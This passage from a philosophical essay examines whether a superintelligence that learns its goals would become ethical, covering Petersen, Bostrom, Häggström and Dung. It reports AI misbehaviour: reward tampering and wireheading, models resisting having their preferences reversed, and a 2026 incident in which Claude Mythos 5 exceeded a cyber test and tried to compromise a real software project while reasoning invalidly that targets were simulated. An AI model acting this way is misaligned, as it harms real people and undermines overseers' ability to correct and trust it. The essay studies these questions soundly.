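Here w is a possible world and Uᵢ(w) is the score that candidate Uᵢ gives it. ν(Uᵢ) is the statement that Uᵢ meets the value criterion, the fixed standard for being the right utility function. P(ν(Uᵢ) | w) is the probability of that statement if w is the actual world. The sum runs over all the candidates, and Û(w) is the AI's estimate of how good w is. The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected value, based on how likely each action is to lead to each world.

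Suppose a paperclip AI has two candidate utility functions. U₁ counts everything shaped like a paperclip, and U₂ counts only clips that someone could use. The AI can turn the whole Earth into clips, which scores 100 on U₁ and 0 on U₂, or run an ordinary factory, which scores 10 on both. The probability of each candidate depends on other facts about the world. If the company left no sign of why it wanted clips, each has a probability of 0.5. If the company's records show that it sells clips to offices, U₁ has a probability of 0.05 and U₂ has 0.95.

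| Outcome | U₁ | U₂ | Û without records | Û with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth becomes clips | 100 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Ordinary factory | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An AI that finds the records will run the factory. But it has to be very confident that its makers wanted usable clips, because converting the Earth has the higher expected score whenever U₁ has a probability above 0.1. An AI that was 80% sure its makers wanted usable clips would still convert the Earth if it had to act at once, because the expected score would be 20, compared with 10 for running the factory. If it could first find out which function was right, its expected score would be 28, so it would have a strong reason to investigate before acting.

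Petersen describes AI-VL as basically a coherence reasoner, because it uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide which beliefs to form. It resembles Thagard's theory only loosely, since the formula covers only the influence of beliefs on goals and averages the candidates instead of accepting some and rejecting others. Petersen grants that AI-VL would require an impossible amount of computation, and that it shifts much of the problem to specifying the value criterion, which nobody knows how to do in detail.

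The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to maximise a reward signal. Bostrom objects that the signal then becomes the AI's final goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program rewarded for winning. If it were intelligent enough, it would realise that it could alter its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happened on the board. A value learner should have no reason to do this. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an example in which an AI's owner calls some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner aims to get the owner to say the word, while a value learner treats the word as a clue to something else, so it would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying it.

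Everitt and Hutter show that a value learner that treats its rewards as evidence can still have a reason to tamper with them. They propose allowing only actions that the agent does not expect, on average, to shift its beliefs about the right utility function. For example, someone can learn that there is milk in the fridge by looking, but deciding to look should not make them more confident that the milk is there. They prove that this restriction removes the incentive to tamper, although how to give the agent suitable starting beliefs remains an open question.

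As another remedy, Petersen suggests giving a reinforcement learner many reward signals at once. The AI would find it harder to game them all together, and it would have to trade them off against each other. This trade-off is a weighted constraint problem of the kind Thagard and Verbeurgt use to model coherence reasoning. Humans seem to have evolved something similar, with rewards for eating and mating that on average led them to reproduce. Petersen concedes that extra signals would help less if the AI could rewire its own reward system.

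### The coherent Caligula

Some philosophers think that coherence alone is enough for ethics. Christine Korsgaard argues that when people choose an end, they treat their own rational choice as the source of its value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, she concludes that valuing anything commits a person to valuing the capacity for rational choice. Since other people have this capacity too, nobody can coherently value it only in themselves. On this view, a Mafioso's way of life is incoherent. If Korsgaard is right, and if intelligence requires coherence, every superintelligence will be ethical.

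Petersen does not rely on this shortcut because it is so controversial. Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, answered Korsgaard with the example of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. It seems that a Caligula could aim to cause as much suffering as possible and still be fully coherent. Other critics reply that something can be a condition of another thing's value without being valuable itself. For example, a cure is valuable only because there is a disease, but nobody has to value the disease.

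Petersen therefore combines coherence with particular beliefs about time and identity. He thinks any superintelligence will have these beliefs, and that they will lead a coherent one to behave ethically.

### Future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all of his future pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would. But he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, and not because of any false belief. Parfit considers this preference irrational. If final goals can be irrational, making paperclips at the expense of all sentient life might be another irrational goal, in which case a rational superintelligence would not have it.

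Bostrom replies that even if the man lacks some sensitivity to objective reasons, he could still be highly intelligent in the sense that matters for the orthogonality thesis.

Petersen objects that this reply depends on a sharp distinction between final and instrumental goals, which specificationism denies. He also argues that Bostrom's own principles count against Parfit's man. Bostrom holds that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals from changing, because its future self is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them. He calls this goal-content integrity.

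Sharon Street describes how this indifference would work in practice for a woman she calls Hortense. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. The plot also has to allow for the fact that her Tuesday self will know every detail of it. She could avoid this by paying for the anaesthetic. Petersen concludes that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week, which violates goal-content integrity and makes her instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's standards.

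This is persuasive about Hortense, but not about every strange goal. Street also describes someone who becomes calmly indifferent to pain every Tuesday. Petersen accepts that this person is coherent, since he always avoids distress and pain does not distress him on Tuesdays. Richard Chappell offers a harder case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). His agent has the same psychology every day and could suffer just as badly on a Tuesday, but he always gives Tuesday suffering no weight, even on Tuesdays, because of the day it falls on. Chappell finds this irrational too, but the agent has no internal conflict, because his preferences never change.

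A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips every day of the week, so it resembles Chappell's agent more than Hortense, and consistency over time does not rule out its goal. Goal-content integrity is also weaker than a requirement of coherence. Bostrom lists situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal, for example to make a commitment others can trust, or to save the space needed to store part of a utility function that it will hardly ever use.

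### From copies to designers

Hortense is so divided that Street is tempted to say two agents share her body. Petersen takes this seriously because he thinks a deep conflict between goals is evidence of more than one agent. Human cases like this are mostly theoretical, but software can easily split and copy itself. Bostrom suggests that programs that can copy themselves, swap memories and download skills might form a "functional soup" instead of a society of separate persons. For some purposes it might then make more sense to count teleological threads, which are series of agents or copies that share final goals.

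Suppose a paperclip AI plans a task on Monday and copies itself to two servers overnight, and one of the copies carries out the task on Tuesday. There may be no fact about whether the AI that planned the task also carried it out. Petersen argues that this makes no difference to the AI, because it has the same reason to want the task done by a copy or a descendant as by its future self. He therefore calls all of these its successors.

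Petersen uses the same point against an old objection in ethics. Thomas Nagel and Parfit both tried to extend people's concern for their own futures into concern for others. Critics reply that people who make a sacrifice get something back later only if the sacrifice was for their own future. This reply relies on what Henry Sidgwick considered common sense, that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental. But if the AI on one server gives up computing time so that its copy can finish a task, it is unclear whether it is helping its own future self or someone else. Bostrom agrees that software could be a person of moral value. Petersen argues that if it could, there is in general no sharp distinction between persons, so the critics cannot assume one.

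The example shows that it is sometimes unclear whether individuals are distinct, but other cases can still be clear. A machine and a human being who have never shared a memory or a plan seem clearly distinct. Petersen therefore needs to show some further connection between the machine and people.

Petersen argues that because the AI designs its successors to pursue its own goals, it must recognise that its predecessors designed it to pursue theirs. Those predecessors include its human designers, and the fact that they are biological hardly matters. Learning their goals is at least highly relevant to learning its own, and may be the same thing. For example, the AI can guess why people want paperclips, and will conclude that it should make useful ones.

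The incompleteness of the AI's goal supports this step. An AI that is still working out what counts as a paperclip can hardly find better evidence than its makers' intentions. Goal-content integrity does not directly support the step, because it gives an agent a reason to preserve its present goals rather than recover its makers' goals.

An AI that follows its designer's wishes is not necessarily ethical, since the designer might be a mad scientist who plans to turn everyone into paperclips. Petersen answers that the scientist is herself a successor in earlier teleological threads, so the AI will see no sharp line between her goals and other people's. While the AI is still learning its goal, there is also no settled fact about which threads it belongs to. It finds many goals, often conflicting, and will look for the most coherent combination of them, as it does with its own conflicting considerations.

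Petersen thinks that ethical reasoning is plausibly the search for coherence among all creatures' goals. Utilitarians and Kantians both seem to recommend reasoning impartially about one's own goals and those of others. The search also resembles coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Bostrom considers this proposal one of the promising options for an AI's values and notes that it is close to reflective equilibrium. Petersen calls a superintelligence "superethical" because it would be exceptionally good at finding such coherence.

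However, the AI has to reconcile everyone's goals, including those of sadists and mad scientists. Whether the result is ethical depends on how much weight each goal gets, as the verdict on Bernardo did. Petersen does not explain how the AI would set the weights.

### Simple goals and the chance of success

The argument does not apply to a superintelligence whose goal is simple enough to need no learning. Engineers might define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, each within an exact tolerance, without telling the AI how to make one. If specifying a goal this way were enough to produce a superintelligence, Petersen writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to think that producing one this way might be impossible, because a goal may be determined partly by the possible means to it. If so, an agent with a vast range of means would necessarily have a complex goal. Bostrom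 thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values, so the AIs to which Petersen's argument does not apply may be the easiest to build.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He would have given a higher figure before reading Bostrom's book, and he expects that Bostrom would give a much lower one. He points out that an argument with many plausible premises can still be improbable, because all of them have to be true. As an illustration with figures that are not Petersen's, if seven independent premises each had an 84% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.84⁷, or about 30%. Raising each premise to 95% would raise the result to about 70%, and lowering one premise from 84% to 50% would reduce it to about 18%.

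Petersen's premises are not independent. Someone who accepts that copying blurs the line between an AI and its successors is more likely to accept that the line between the AI and its predecessors is also blurred. Such links make it more likely that all the premises are true. Even if one of the premises is false, a superintelligence could be ethical for some other reason.

Petersen thinks a 30% chance is high enough to affect how people spend money. Donors who pay for AI safety research could be saving people from starvation instead, and too much caution might delay a friendly superintelligence that could help end famine and cancer. But he gives the opposing view a 70% chance of being right, and he agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

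## Objections to the argument and the evidence on them

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that an agent can search for the best means to any end, so becoming better at the search does not limit which ends it has. Bostrom adds that even if some beliefs can move people to act without a desire, a very intelligent machine might have desires strong enough to override them. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

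Petersen can accept most of this, because his argument covers only machines that have to learn a complex goal. The main disagreement is over what that learning involves. Later defenders of orthogonality answer other critics and do not discuss his chapter, so some objections here apply their reasoning to it.

### Learning a goal and changing it

Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The AI cannot look inside, so it guesses the values by studying the person who described them. Better guesses change its beliefs about the goal and may greatly change its behaviour, but the goal stays the same. Bostrom writes, "Learning does not change the goal", in a passage that Petersen quotes in his later paper, *Machines learning values*.

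While this AI is unsure what the envelope contains, it has little reason to harm people, because it thinks harming them would probably violate the values inside. Once it is sure, its behaviour depends on those values. The envelope is the value criterion, so whoever fills it decides whether the AI turns out well.

This is a problem for the step from the AI's goal to its designers' goals. An AI that is unsure what counts as a paperclip need not care why its makers wanted any. Suppose its value criterion is the ordinary meaning of the English word. It would study dictionaries and the way people talk, and it might conclude that a paperclip is still a paperclip when nobody is left to use it. It would have learned a complex goal, but it would have used its makers' reasons only as evidence of how people use the word.

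Petersen accepts Bostrom's description and is happy to count this kind of discovery as learning. He also changes his account of coherence. In 2017 he hoped to escape Hume's dilemma by holding that coherence was too formal to be a goal. In 2020 he says that maximal coherence could be called the fixed final goal of such an agent, but that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because it must already have some aims to satisfy, such as getting food. On this account, coherence helps an agent make its aims more specific and balance them, but the aims must come from somewhere else.

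An agent that can revise its goals also faces the temptation to change its desires to match its beliefs. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. An example is someone who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they were probably sour. A paperclip AI would similarly have a motive to count tiny, flimsy clips as paperclips, since it could make more of them. Coherence does not prevent this, because giving up a goal can remove a conflict just as well as achieving it.

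### Why honour the makers' goals?

The mathematician Olle Häggström explains why a machine would usually keep the goal it has. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagines a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its current goal will almost always lead to more paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

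In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that orders the maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

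By the same reasoning, a machine that has settled on a goal would treat its makers' intentions as just another fact about its history, and would honour them only if doing so served that goal.

People who understand that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led them to reproduce do not usually make reproduction their final goal, and many use contraception. A defender could reply that evolution, unlike an AI's designers, has no intentions. But people can also understand the intentions of those who shaped them without adopting those intentions. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family business may understand exactly what they wanted and still become a nurse.

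These comparisons are less convincing when an agent doesn't yet know what its goal is. Häggström assumes that a superintelligence would see its final goal clearly, and he thinks people are ready to try out new goals because they are confused about what they want. Bostrom likewise suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Petersen's machine starts out similarly unsure of its goal. Häggström's argument therefore doesn't entirely rule out Petersen's while the machine is still learning, provided that the machine's value criterion makes its makers' intentions relevant.

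### Starting values and weights

Even a machine that respects its makers' goals may inherit bad ones, and coherence could only organise them better, as it would for the coherent Caligula. In a later paper, Petersen calls the comfort his 2017 chapter offered "pretty cold" and says the outcome depends on well-chosen starting values. He proposes giving an AI many simple values that it would combine into a complex one.

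If designers wanted an AI to promote human happiness but rewarded it only for seeing smiles, it might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces, as Yudkowsky has warned. Petersen would also reward it for laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports of happiness, a lack of coercion, certain brain scans and other signs. The AI could discount any one sign that conflicted with enough of the others. To balance them all, it might have to form a theory of the single thing they all indicate. Designers could apply the same method to ethics by giving the AI simple aversions, for example to violence, and letting it work out principles that explain when violence is justified.

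Petersen calls the main difficulty the "recipe problem", since it is hard to know which mixture of simple values would produce a friendly goal. People can usually work out a recipe by trial and error, but the first error with a superintelligence would probably leave no chance to try again. The proposal may still be a good way to design an AI. But it makes good behaviour depend on the designers' choice of simple values, so it gives little support to the idea that superintelligences would become ethical automatically.

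The recipe has to include weights. Petersen returns to the example of Howard Raiffa, the decision theorist who had an offer from Harvard while he was at Columbia, and imagines that Raiffa and his wife scored each university for research, comfort and culture. The last two columns show the weighted sums of these scores under different weights.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
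|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard is better on two of the three objectives, but Columbia has the higher unweighted total, and either can score higher depending on how the objectives are weighted. Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because some ways of balancing their aims really are better for them. In the actual case, the Raiffas scored ten objectives, then spent a week acting as though they had committed themselves, to see how well they slept.

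The weights are harder to test when the goals belong to different people. Suppose the three columns of scores belonged to three people instead of three objectives. Two would be better off with the first option, and the third would be much better off with the second. The first option would win a majority vote, but the second would have the higher unweighted total. None of the three could try both options and report which was better for everyone.

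An AI that combined all creatures' goals would also have to decide how much weight to give animals' interests. If software can be a person of moral value, and every person's goals count equally, an AI could shift the result in its favour by making a million copies of itself. Ruling this out would require a principle about whose goals count, which coherence does not supply.

It is also unclear how coherent a superintelligence would try to be. Bostrom notes that a bookmaker can exploit people whose probabilities are inconsistent by offering them bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker may gain little from removing every inconsistency, which takes effort. Petersen suspects that an intelligent agent must seek coherence. Even if he is right, an agent could seek enough coherence to plan well without trying to reconcile everyone's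 goals.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A different argument for optimism starts from what a superintelligence would understand. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think the claim about control requires general intelligence, meaning a greater degree of human-like intelligence. But they argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving given goals. If the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, its conclusion does not follow.

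Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to carry out orders. A general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They also imagine a superintelligent program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI say it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the board could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

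Häggström replies that the machine could consider that thought but would reject it. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", the thought is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe false things. If the phrase means something else, such as "prevents more suffering", the machine can agree that the thought is true without caring about it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

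He later concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals of this kind. The assumption would fail if three disputed views were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Even if it were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace humans with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

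The philosopher Leonard Dung also separates moral understanding from motivation. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, he argues that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on those answers. If it wants only paperclips, its moral knowledge gives it no reason to want anything else.

One objection is that people reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung suggests that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reflection. This view of final goals seems too narrow, since Bostrom describes someone who has no particular liking for children, decides to have one, and correctly expects to value the child for its own sake. Dung also suggests that machines differ from people because training may fix a machine's final goals independently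 of its reasoning. This is more plausible, but it depends on how engineers build the machine.

Dung then considers moral internalism, the view that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. If a superintelligence could also know the moral facts, internalism seems to guarantee that it would be moral. Dung replies that internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist can conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, so internalism does not rule out such a machine.

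The optimist's argument also relies on moral realism and internalism, which are both controversial. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

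Dung's case is strong against anyone who expects moral knowledge to produce good behaviour, but Petersen's argument does not rely on that expectation. His AI is trying to find out what its own goal is, and other people's goals are supposed to become part of the answer. But an AI could work out the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, agree that ethics recommends it, and treat this as a fact about people rather than as part of its own goal. To rule that out, Petersen needs the step that connects the AI's goal to its makers' goals.

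Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities without having certain goals. The philosopher Peter Railton comes close to this. He uses evidence about psychopaths' cognitive deficits to suggest that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Dung answers that reinforcement learning can make a system very good at maximising almost any reward. For example, some systems have learned to score highly in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

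Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with a possible middle position between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. An AI's goal might change over time until it reaches one of a limited number of stable end points. If the orthogonality thesis is true, nearly any goal can be an end point, and if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, there is only one. Thagard's theory fits the middle position well, because it allows several coherent sets of goals and makes the result depend on which elements the solver favours at the start. If the middle position is correct, designers would have to start the AI close enough to a good end point to reach it.

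### Evidence from current models

Language models provide some evidence on whether more coherent preferences are also better ones. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt gave a model two outcomes and asked which it preferred. The researchers repeated the comparisons with the order reversed and estimated how often the model would choose each outcome.

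They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The model's probability of preferring x to y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If x and y have the same average utility, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as x's average utility increases relative to y's. The more accurately these utilities predict a model's choices, the closer its preferences are to a single consistent ranking.

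The utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models also had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of triples, meaning that they preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would have them in 25% of triples.

Some of these consistent preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny valuing some nationalities more than others if asked directly. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in future, as one would expect from goal-content integrity.

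Other results were more encouraging. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion. Their preferences were also more alike, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training data overlaps, in which case the similarity would be little evidence that they were converging on a correct morality. Retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly reduced its political bias, even in new situations, which suggests that training strongly influences what a model values.

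These findings count against the idea that a consistent ranking is enough for good values, but they test Petersen's argument only indirectly. Coherence among beliefs, principles and goals requires much more than a consistent ranking. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not refuse the choice or explain it. The researchers got the figure of ten lives by fitting curves to many answers, not from a decision to sacrifice anyone. When they asked open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time. The models date from early 2025 or before, are far from superintelligent, and were not trying to learn a final goal by reconciling everyone's aims.

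An incident in July 2026 gives evidence about behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such conditions as deliberately permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to compromise a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

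Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

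This looks like Dung's gap between moral understanding and motivation, but there are other explanations. The model answered the direct questions separately, so it may not have made the same judgment while it was attacking. It may also have believed that nobody real was involved. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, so that belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

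Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence, and its task was to retrieve data, not to work out what its final goal should be. If it did judge the attack harmful while carrying it out, its judgment and behaviour did not cohere. Petersen might expect a more coherent machine to avoid this conflict, but it could do so either by calling off the attack or by ceasing to care about the harm. Which is more coherent depends on the machine's other goals and their weights.
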